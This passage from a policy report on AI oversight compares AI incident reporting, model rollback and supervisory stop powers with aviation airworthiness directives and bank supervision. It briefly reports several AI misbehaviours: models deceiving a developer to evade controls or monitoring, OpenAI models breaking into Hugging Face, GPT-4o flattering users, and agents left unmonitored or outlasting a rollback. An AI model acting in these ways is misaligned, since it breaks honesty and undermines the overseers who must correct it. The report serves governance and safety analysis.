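| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
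| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

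#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

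The code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets more exact deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

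The AI Office can also ask for documents and other information without waiting for an incident. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself, through an API or with access to source code, and the Commission can ultimately restrict a model or order its withdrawal. These powers are closer to supervision than anything in the three state laws. But an official has to request information and explain why, whereas a bank examiner receives internal reports every day.

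The Act includes the number of business and individual users among the criteria for deciding whether a model has systemic risk. But it does not require developers to provide regular usage figures that would let regulators calculate incident rates.

#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three are unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

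Only the fourth kind covers an event in which nobody has yet been harmed. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It does not apply to deception during a test designed to bring out this behaviour.

These conditions are hard to meet. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would generally not have to report the theft to California, while a signatory of the European code would have to report it within five days. The Hugging Face break-in is less clear. No injuries have been reported, so the duty to report it would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how much the danger had increased. Aviation regulators would want to know about an event like this precisely because it ended without serious harm.

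The law also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state therefore gets regular information about models that the public may not know exist.

But the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the assessment behind it. The office's staff also cannot open a company's internal incident log to look for events it should have reported. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant, by contrast, reads the plant staff's problem reports each morning. The main deterrent to violations, including failure to report an incident, is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a frontier developer.

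The public will see little of this material because the state exempts both incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the versions sent to the legislature and the governor may omit information that companies call trade secrets. Some secrecy is justified because a report could describe a weakness that attackers might use.

#### New York and Illinois

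New York put its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and publish annual reports, and it could borrow staff and methods from the department's examiners.

Illinois will also require regular summaries of risk from internal use (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, and these audits might expose unreported incidents if the auditor can see internal records. The audits and the required safety framework start in 2028, a year after the disclosure and whistleblower duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort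 to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

It is too early to say how well any of these laws work. Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have published how many reports it received in 2026. California must produce annual reports of anonymised, combined information starting January 1, 2027. A very low number of reports from companies would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few incidents occurred, that few met the definition or that companies did not notice them.

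### Summaries of what people ask AI to do

Regulators could learn more about how people use AI systems from their conversations, but few people would want a government official reading them. Developers have built systems that summarise large numbers of conversations without showing individual ones to an analyst. Anthropic described one, called Clio, in 2024.

Clio first has an AI model write a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups that come from too few people or conversations, and another automated check looks for private information the earlier steps missed. An analyst sees only the remaining groups, such as "help debugging a website", and how common each one is. In a test on artificial conversations with known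 topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy.

Such summaries could give a regulator the missing usage figures, which it could use to compare incidents with the amount of each kind of use. The summaries might show that medical questions had doubled since a new model came out, or that many accounts were sending nearly identical requests. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that was producing spam for search engines.

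The summaries are much less useful for rare dangers. A single person trying to make a biological weapon would be in a group too small to appear, so developers need separate systems that search for serious misuse. The summaries also cannot show what someone did after the conversation ended, and they leave out business customers whose data the developer has agreed not to keep. If the model that writes the summaries omits something, a regulator who sees only the final groups will probably miss it too.

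#### Privacy, secrets and surveillance

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and removing names may not be enough to protect them. A group of conversations labelled "questions from employees of a small clinic about a colleague's behaviour" could still identify someone. Clio's safeguards reduce this risk but give no mathematical guarantee. A regulator could set larger minimum group sizes and ask only about a fixed list of subjects. Both limits would make the figures less detailed, which seems acceptable when the aim is to calculate rates.

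Developers also worry about trade secrets, since a breakdown of use by industry would help a competitor decide what to build. Confidential reporting addresses much of this concern if the regulator can protect the data. The government could decide in advance which items a company may withhold from published figures, as NHTSA does. The complaints about Tesla suggest that companies should not be allowed to withhold the account of what happened.

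The objection about state surveillance is harder to answer. A government that receives statistics about medical questions today could ask for statistics about protests next year, and for names after that. Legal demands on AI companies have already gone beyond statistics. In 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted. It later ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations.

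Supporters of usage reporting can reply that companies would keep the conversations and regulators would receive only totals. This reply is strong if the law forbids the regulator to request identifiable conversations without a court order and bars other agencies from using the data. Limits set only by the regulator's own policy would make it weak, because a later administration could change them. Supervisors also need to check that the totals are correct, which they could do without opening real conversations by running the company's software on invented ones.

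### Use and harm that nobody records

All of these methods depend on somebody having the data. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies on their own computers, and the developer receives no logs from them. Websites can count downloads, but a downloaded copy may sit unused or serve a million people. Cloud companies could report how much their customers use the open models they host. That would cover part of the use, but someone who wanted to avoid attention would run the model elsewhere.

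Developers of the largest open models must still report incidents, but they can report only the ones they hear about. A developer might learn from the news or the police that criminals had used its model. It could not look up the criminals' conversation with the model, count similar attempts or tell whether the criminals had first removed the model's safeguards.

Other harm goes unrecorded because nobody connects it with AI. The victim of a phone fraud may not know that software produced the caller's voice. A hacked company may find the damaged files without learning that an AI agent wrote the attack code, and a patient who gets the wrong treatment may never hear that the doctor consulted a chatbot. Similarly, a crash can be missing from NHTSA's data because the driver did not mention that the automation was on. Police, hospitals and security firms could routinely ask whether AI was involved,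 but many of the people they asked would not know.

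## How aviation corrects aircraft already in service

If an incident report reveals a danger that other aircraft of the same type may share, aviation regulators can order every operator of that type to deal with it. The FAA calls this work continued operational safety. Its strongest tool is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, change or stop flying a type of aircraft. In November 2025, regulators used directives to make airlines replace faulty software on thousands of airliners, mostly by going back to an earlier version. This software reversal is the closest precedent for rolling back an AI model.

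### From a report to an order

The FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data*, an order to the agency's own staff, sets out what happens after a report arrives. A senior engineer, or preferably a group, first sorts the incoming reports. If a danger is urgent, the FAA convenes an emergency board and can start on a directive before finishing its analysis. If the risk is negligible, the FAA takes no action but keeps the record, because later reports may show the problem is worse than it seemed. Other potential hazards go to an engineer, who estimates the risk and compares it with the FAA's guidelines.

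The case goes to a Corrective Action Review Board if the risk estimate is above two-thirds of a guideline or if the engineer recommends a binding order. The board includes at least three other engineers and people who know flight testing, maintenance and production. Someone who did not do the analysis must check it before the board reviews it. If the board cannot agree, the manager of the responsible office decides. If the risk is above the guideline and the board decides to do nothing, that manager must sign a memo accepting the risk.

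The manufacturer usually proposes the remedy, which might be an inspection, a new part, a limit on how crews may use the aircraft, a software update or a grounding of the whole fleet. FAA engineers compare the options by how well they work, how quickly airlines can carry them out, and how much they cost. If the manufacturer is unwilling or unable to act, or has gone out of business, the FAA has to develop a remedy itself.

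The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive if a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. Normally it publishes a proposal, considers public comments and issues a final rule with a deadline. In urgent cases it skips the comments, and in an emergency it sends the directive straight to the aircraft's owners and operators. *Airworthiness Directives*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), makes directives legally binding on whoever operates the aircraft. An airline that ignores one commits a new violation on every flight.

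An airline can ask the FAA to approve a different way of meeting a directive. It must keep records showing which directives apply to each aircraft and how it complied with them, and FAA inspectors can check these records against the aircraft.

The aviation authority of the country where an aircraft was designed is responsible for correcting that type worldwide. Other authorities usually adopt its directives for the aircraft on their own registers, but they can also act alone.

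### How the FAA calculates the risk

Before the FAA introduced a numerical method for large airliners in 2011, it relied mainly on engineering judgement, according to the FAA's *PS-AIR-25-05-R1*, a draft policy from 2025. The draft revision of the method itself is the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*. For a fault that occurs at a steady rate, the basic formula is:

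**Expected deaths = failures per flight hour × total flight hours × chance that a failure causes an accident × share of occupants killed × number of people on board**

Total flight hours are the number of aircraft multiplied by the average hours each flies per day and the number of days. Parts that wear out need a different calculation, because their failure rate rises with age.

The table gives the draft's guidelines for aircraft carrying at least 150 people. For smaller aircraft, engineers leave out the number of people on board and use correspondingly lower limits, so that a danger to a small aircraft does not look unimportant just because fewer people would die.

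| What the engineer estimates | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Deaths over the fleet's remaining life if nobody fixes the fault | 3 |
| One person's risk of death if nobody fixes the fault | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Deaths while airlines are carrying out the fix | 3, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident |
| One person's risk of death while airlines are carrying out the fix | Consider urgent action above 1 in 1 million per flight hour; no passenger flights above 1 in 100,000 |

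These are guidelines, and the board may consider other factors.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a valve fails once per million flight hours, and 1 failure in 100 causes a crash that kills 80 percent of the 180 people on board. The fleet has 400 aircraft, each of which will fly eight hours a day for another 20 years.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining flight hours | 400 × 8 × 7,300 days | 23.4 million |
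| Expected valve failures | 23.4 million ÷ 1 million | 23.4 |
| Expected crashes | 23.4 × 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Expected deaths | 0.234 × 0.8 × 180 | 34 |

The fault exposes a passenger to a risk of 8 in a billion per flight hour, well under the guideline for individual risk. But it is expected to cause 34 deaths, far above the guideline of 3, so it probably needs a directive.

The deadline for airlines to act follows from the same numbers. The fleet accumulates about 0.0046 expected deaths a day, so it would reach the guideline of 3 after 651 days. Suppose the FAA and the manufacturer need six months to prepare the fix, and airlines then have a year to install it. The average aircraft would fly with the fault for one year, the six months of preparation plus half the installation period. The fleet would accumulate about 1.7 expected deaths, which would normally be acceptable. If the valve had already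 caused a catastrophic accident, the guideline would be 1 and the fix would have to come within about 217 days.

The hardest number to estimate is usually the chance that a failure leads to an accident. In one of the draft handbook's examples, nine entertainment control units have short-circuited and one has burned through its case. The engineer has to estimate how often a burned case would start a fire that nobody could put out. The calculation uses 1 in 20, which puts the risk slightly above the guideline. A note on the worksheet uses 1 in 4, which would make the risk five times as high. The worksheet also allows 400 days for the repair, although its inputs imply about 4,800. These are slips in a draft, but they show why a second person needs to check the work.

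*Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. It also found no explicit guidance on how uncertainty should affect decisions. The draft handbook now recommends repeating the calculation with higher and lower estimates when a number is very uncertain.

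### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered a flight-control program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manuals.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7. It gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual on how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor that was moving the tail. The directive was an interim measure that did not name MCAS and left the software and the sensor unchanged.

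In December, FAA engineers used the numerical method to estimate that if nobody fixed the design, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life, killing more than 2,000 people. That risk clearly called for a design change under the FAA's own standards. The House Transportation Committee made the analysis public a year later.

The aircraft kept flying because Boeing was already working on new software, and the FAA believed that the instructions to pilots would control the risk until the software was ready. The danger also looked much smaller over a few months than over several decades. The analysis assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, 15 accidents would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Only about 350 aircraft were in service that winter, so at that rate the chance of another crash in any four months was roughly 1 in 80.

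On March 10, 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA's risk estimate was probably much too low, though the agency may have been unlucky. The estimate depended on how reliably pilots would respond, and there was already reason for doubt. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had developed the same fault, and its crew had recovered with help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor as the directive instructed but still could not regain control.

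China grounded the 737 MAX on March 11 and the European Union on March 12. The FAA, the authority responsible for overseeing the design, followed on March 13. The U.S. grounding lasted until November 2020. MCAS had been part of the aircraft from the beginning, so airlines had no earlier software version to go back to.

### The A320 software fix of November 2025

Airlines did have an earlier version when a problem appeared in the Airbus A320 family. On October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US investigation, as reported in AeroInside's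 *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The crew diverted to Tampa.

Technicians had traced an A320's sudden descent to one of its flight-control computers by November 5, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). Airbus then found that a software version called L104 could make this type of computer vulnerable to solar flares, bursts of radiation from the sun. It warned airlines on November 28 in an *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is responsible for Airbus designs, and the FAA both issued emergency directives the same day.

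| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | The nose of JetBlue flight 1230 drops without a command from the pilots |
| November 28 | Airbus alerts airlines; EASA and the FAA issue emergency directives |
| November 29 | EASA's directive takes effect |
| December 1 | Fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still need the fix |
| December 17 | Airbus publishes fuller instructions for the replacement |
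| January 5, 2026 | The FAA publishes its directive as a formal rule and invites comments |
| July 8, 2026 | EASA issues a revised directive that also permits other safe versions |

EASA was concerned that a stronger movement could overload the aircraft's structure. Its emergency directive required airlines to replace L104 with the earlier version, L103+, before an affected aircraft's next flight. The one exception allowed an airline to make up to three flights without passengers to take an aircraft somewhere for the work. The EASA *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive, keeps both the requirement and the exception.

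The work was easy on most aircraft. *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (ch-aviation, 2025) reported that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft on the US register were affected, and that each needed three hours of labour costing $255, plus any parts.

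By December 1, Airbus was helping airlines modify the last 100 or so aircraft (Airbus, 2025). There was still some disruption, with the Colombian airline Avianca closing bookings for travel dates until December 8, according to ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus*.

Almost all the repairs took three days, but 29 days had passed between the JetBlue flight and the order. Affected aircraft kept carrying passengers during that time. A faster diagnosis could have saved weeks, far more than a faster way to install software would have.

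The diagnosis did not have to be complete, however. EASA's directive calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor." Experts have since disputed whether solar radiation or a switch between two computers caused the movement, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. If the newer software was at fault, going back to L103+ made sense under either explanation, because airlines already had experience with the older version.

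### What an AI rollback would need

AI developers sometimes roll back their models too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's tests had not stopped the release, but after users complained, the company began restoring the previous version three days later. It did not need a regulator's order to do this, and users did not have to install anything.

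To require such a rollback, a regulator would need most of the things that made the A320 directive work. The table shows which of them exist for hosted models (which run on computers the developer controls), open-weight models, and agents that have already started acting.

| Requirement | Hosted model | Open weights | Agents already acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of affected units | Developer can record which version answers each request | No list of copies | Exists only if someone tracks each agent and the accounts it can use |
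| A responsible party able to act | Developer | Each person or company running a copy | Developer, customer or both |
| A tested earlier version | Often available | May exist, but users need not switch | Can guide future actions but cannot reverse past ones |
| A way to ground the fleet | Developer can stop serving the model | Hosting companies can stop; private users can continue | Possible if someone can halt the agents and cancel their access |

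#### Hosted models

A hosted model is in some ways easier to correct than an aircraft, since one company can change the version that millions of people use. But the regulator has to define the version precisely. A model's behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, its safety filters and the tools it can use, so restoring the old weights alone might not restore the old behaviour. EASA faced a similar problem with the A320. Its directive lists the affected computers by part number, and the agency later had to clarify which computers were affected and which were safe.

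The developer may not control every copy either. Large cloud companies host some models for their own customers, and a developer's staff may use several versions the public never sees. A supervisor would need a current list of all these copies before an emergency. Afterwards, it could check the developer's records and send test requests to see which version responds.

The earlier version also has to be good enough to use. A developer should keep that version's weights, settings and test results, along with enough computing power to run it at short notice. It may still be more vulnerable than its successor to new kinds of attack, or have the same fault. If a dangerous behaviour came from training data that every version shared, the developer, like Boeing with MCAS, would have to build a fix while the model was restricted or switched off.

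A way to switch the model off is therefore still necessary, and it needs planning. EASA allowed aircraft already in flight to land before it required the fix. Hospitals and businesses might similarly need time to finish urgent work, perhaps with the model's riskiest tools disabled. A regulator could allow narrow exceptions for this, as EASA did for flights without passengers.

#### Deciding when to order a rollback

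For ordinary faults, a regulator could adapt the FAA's formula. If an agent accidentally deletes a customer's files once per million tasks, and customers give it 10 million tasks a day, the regulator should expect ten deletions a day. The regulator could estimate how many of these would cause serious harm and set a deadline for the fix.

The calculation is less useful for deliberate misuse. A model's safeguards may fail more often after someone publishes instructions for breaking them, which isn't true of a valve. Thousands of people could try a newly discovered trick on the same day. The FAA has a related problem with deliberate electronic interference, and it responds by bringing in cybersecurity specialists and restricting access to the evidence. An AI regulator could do the same, but it should be more willing to act before it can estimate a failure rate.

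It should also be cautious about interim measures that depend on users. A developer might respond to a dangerous fault by telling customers to check an agent's work more carefully. The 737 MAX directive similarly relied on pilots, who had far more training than most people who use AI.

#### Open weights

When an aircraft manufacturer has gone out of business, the FAA can develop a remedy itself and order operators to apply it, because it knows who they are. This approach could only partly work for open weights. A government could order large hosting companies to remove a model, and the developer could publish a safer version. Businesses with a reputation to protect would probably switch. But nobody has a register of the people running private copies, and those who want the dangerous behaviour have no reason to give it up.

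#### Agents that have already acted

Rolling back an agent's model does not undo changes the agent has already made. It may have sent messages, moved money or installed a program that keeps running without the model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, restoring an earlier model version would not have repaired the affected systems or shown what the models had accessed or changed. Someone would still have to find the agent's running tasks, cancel its passwords and inspect every system it could have reached. Stopping an agent is much harder if it has been using an employee's password than if it has its own account and a complete record of its actions.

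## From a supervisor's finding to an order to stop

A developer can quickly restore an earlier version of a hosted model, but someone first has to decide that this is necessary. If the developer and its supervisor disagree about the danger, the outcome depends on what the supervisor can do next. Bank supervisors have a series of increasingly severe measures, often called a ladder. In March 2023, two large banks collapsed before their supervisors had used the most severe ones.

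### The ladder of powers

| Step | At a bank | A possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Examiners ask why a business is growing so fast | Supervisors ask why a test result changed between two checkpoints |
| Written finding | A letter tells the board about a weakness | A letter says that the company's monitoring misses some internal agents |
| Deadline | The bank has 90 days to respond with a plan | The developer must monitor those agents by a set date |
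| Formal order | A binding order, sometimes with a fine | A binding order to run particular tests |
| Restriction of business | Limits on growth, dividends or new products | No new releases, or no internal use of a model |
| Loss of licence | The bank closes | No more training above a set size |

The standard theory of such ladders comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. A regulator begins with persuasion, moves to harsher measures if the company does not cooperate, and returns to milder ones when it does. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the measures as a pyramid because the regulator should use the mild ones at the bottom most often. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI and stresses its main condition, that companies must believe the regulator will go further if they ignore it.

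Enforcement measures between a letter and closure are important. A regulator that can only write letters or close the company will mostly write letters, since closure is out of proportion to almost every fault.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, served mainly technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were above the limit for public insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

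The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank together with California's banking regulator, reviewed its own work after the failure. The review's *Executive Summary* reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Examiners notice weak management of interest rate risk but issue no formal finding |
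| November 2, 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash |
| May 31, 2022 | They issue three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | The bank starts failing its own liquidity stress tests |
| August 17, 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank for the first time since at least 2017 and then start drafting an enforcement agreement |
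| November 15, 2022 | They issue their first formal finding on interest rate risk |
| December 1, 2022 | An internal memo reports that clients have withdrawn a net $49 billion so far that year |
| February 14, 2023 | Staff name the bank in a briefing to the Federal Reserve Board about rising interest rates |
| March 8, 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on securities and a plan to raise capital |
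| March 9, 2023 | Customers withdraw more than $40 billion |
| March 10, 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |

Managers expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on the last day, which would have brought the two-day total to about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. Supervisors had taken months over each step, and the bank failed within two days of its announcement. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days, which seemed fast at the time.

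#### What supervisors did not see

Until 2021 the bank belonged to a group of smaller banks that received lighter supervision. Supervisors rated its liquidity "strong", partly because a standard ratio made its deposits look stable. The ratio did not show that the deposits were in large uninsured accounts whose holders were likely to withdraw at the same time. The hours scheduled for supervising the bank fell by more than 40 percent from 2017 to 2020, while the bank grew rapidly.

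A larger and more experienced team took over in 2021. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the Fed had handled this change badly (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). The new team quickly found that the bank managed its liquidity poorly, but still believed the bank had enough cash. As late as January 2023, supervisors thought the liquidity rating might go either up or down, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

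#### What they saw and did not act on

In 2021, supervisors told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they felt policymakers would not support it. That autumn, a new team of supervisors considered giving the bank a failing grade for governance. But colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and the new team decided it needed more evidence.

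The bank received the failing grade in August 2022. The Federal Reserve explains that a grade that low normally leads to an enforcement agreement. Staff at several offices had to review the draft agreement, and they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything to it. When the bank failed, they had been working on the agreement for about seven months and still had not delivered it.

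The bank's stress tests gave supervisors another reason to act. From July 2022, a federal rule required the bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, and by the end of August its own model showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of this shortfall as "operational", meaning the bank had assets but had not arranged ways to turn them into cash quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concludes that supervisors should have sent an urgent finding ordering the bank to raise more liquidity.

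More hours, better measures and more experienced examiners could have helped supervisors see the dangers they missed. They would have done less to shorten the delays, because by late 2021 the team already had the evidence and the legal power to go further. But the two problems were connected, because supervisors who thought the bank had plenty of cash saw less need to hurry.

#### Why they waited

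The Federal Reserve found that bank supervisors wanted "ironclad" evidence of what had already gone wrong and spent too little time on future risks. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this.

That explanation is disputed. The review partly blames policies that predate Michael Barr, who ordered it and became head of supervision in 2022. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that supervisors had been assertive enough, but about procedures and the wrong risks. The list of findings partly supports this. Of the 31 open findings, 15 concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, and only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates. But those seven were about the right risks, and six had been open for 16 months.

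Supervisors were also acting late before 2018. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general examined 35 earlier bank failures and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not forced the banks to deal with them in time. The pressure that staff described may have made an existing problem worse.

### Credit Suisse

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, was far more active at Credit Suisse. From 2018 to 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and listed 382 points for the bank to deal with, 113 of them high-risk or critical. Between 2012 and the bank's collapse, it completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. It also demanded extra capital and restricted some of the bank's activities.

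None of this restored confidence in Credit Suisse after years of scandals and losses. The bank met the capital and liquidity requirements, but in March 2023 customers withdrew money so quickly that it nearly became insolvent. The Swiss authorities supported a takeover by its rival UBS, announced on March 19.

FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) identifies several powers the agency lacked. It could not impose fines or regularly publish its enforcement cases. Switzerland also had no senior managers regime, which makes named executives personally answerable for particular parts of a bank. FINMA could intervene in Credit Suisse's strategy only if it could show that the strategy created risks the bank had not sufficiently limited, for example by holding enough capital.

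An agency explaining a failure has an interest in saying that it needed more power. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that FINMA already had broad powers and never used the strongest. But revoking a global bank's licence could have started the panic that FINMA was trying to prevent, and the bank's managers presumably knew this. Fines and publicity would have been easier to use, but they might not have worked, since Credit Suisse had already paid fines in other cases and received a lot of bad publicity.

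### Proposals for stopping an AI developer

Wills would give supervisors legal powers to prohibit or delay the deployment of a frontier model, order changes to it, or undo a deployment, though the last power would work mainly for hosted models. Wills's system would also have the equivalent of a licence, because a developer that refused supervision could not train large models. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* acknowledges that supervisors sometimes exercise such power with little accountability, which is a good reason to allow appeals against their orders.

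Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor at each company with authority to stop three things:

- the start of a training run above a set amount of computing power
- the release of a model above a set level of capability
- the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person with authority to order a stop would not report to the chief executive, and a shared industry fund would pay the supervisors. An emergency stop would be short unless the independent body extended it, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal. Supervisors would also record their decisions not to act, so others could review them.

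The authority to order a stop could begin as a contract, which would be quicker to arrange than a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company could withdraw from the contract or move its work elsewhere when a stop became expensive, so lasting authority would need legislation. They also want the stops on training and release to take effect only after a set number of companies have signed, because a company that accepted them alone could fall behind its competitors. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision records it recommends.

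A company also needs to practice using its power to stop a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask each company to show that someone has used this power or tested it under independent observation. A drill could reveal, for example, that nobody on duty at night has permission to halt a training run.

Charnock and colleagues propose a path for evaluators' concerns that also ends outside the company, with a government body. That body would receive a largely unredacted report, and the agreement would define in advance which concerns were serious enough to send to it.

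Such a path matters only when the company resists, and often it will not. During a three-week exercise at Anthropic, METR found a fault that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal. Charnock and colleagues also warn that companies may be less willing to invite evaluators who can report them to the government.

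### What governments can already do

#### The European Union

The EU has the most complete sequence of legal enforcement steps for general-purpose AI models. The AI Office can request documents and evaluate models, then escalate to a formal dialogue with the developer. If that fails, the European Commission can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

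The AI Office can use these powers only on problems it knows about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, possibly because the law is unclear about what developers must report. An official reading the company's incident log would not have needed to wait for a report.

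#### The United States

The US government has no comparable series of escalating measures, but in June 2026 it went almost directly to the most severe step. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Ten days before the withdrawal, the president had signed the executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing.

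In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) adds that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Thomas regards this as improvised regulation and proposes an industry body under government supervision. Its staff would examine developers and impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring. The government agency would handle major violations and could suspend a model or impose large fines. A developer could appeal to the industry body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

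This would supply the missing middle steps, but it could also cause delays like those at Silicon Valley Bank, where several offices had to agree on one document. Thomas would reduce that risk by letting the agency act directly against a developer if the industry body was too slow.

### Whether officials would use the power

Officials who halt a leading AI company can expect immediate complaints. Customers lose a service, investors lose money, and politicians may say a rival country is catching up. Even if the officials were right, nobody can be sure that the disaster they prevented would have happened. Supervisors hesitated for more than a year over Silicon Valley Bank, which mattered much less politically than OpenAI or Anthropic does now.

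The June episode shows that a government will sometimes stop such a company anyway. It is weaker evidence that supervisors would, because they would have to work with the company again the next day. When political leaders intervene suddenly and then negotiate in private, other developers learn little about what they must do to avoid the same treatment.

One answer is to agree in advance on triggers that require action, so that action doesn't depend on an official's courage. American banking has had such a system, called prompt corrective action, since 1991. Regulators must restrict a bank when its capital falls below set levels, and must normally close it if the capital is nearly gone.

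These triggers did not help with Silicon Valley Bank because its reported capital stayed above them until the run. The rules let the bank leave losses on unsold securities out of that figure. Under the rules in force before 2019, its reported capital in December 2022 would have been $1.9 billion lower.

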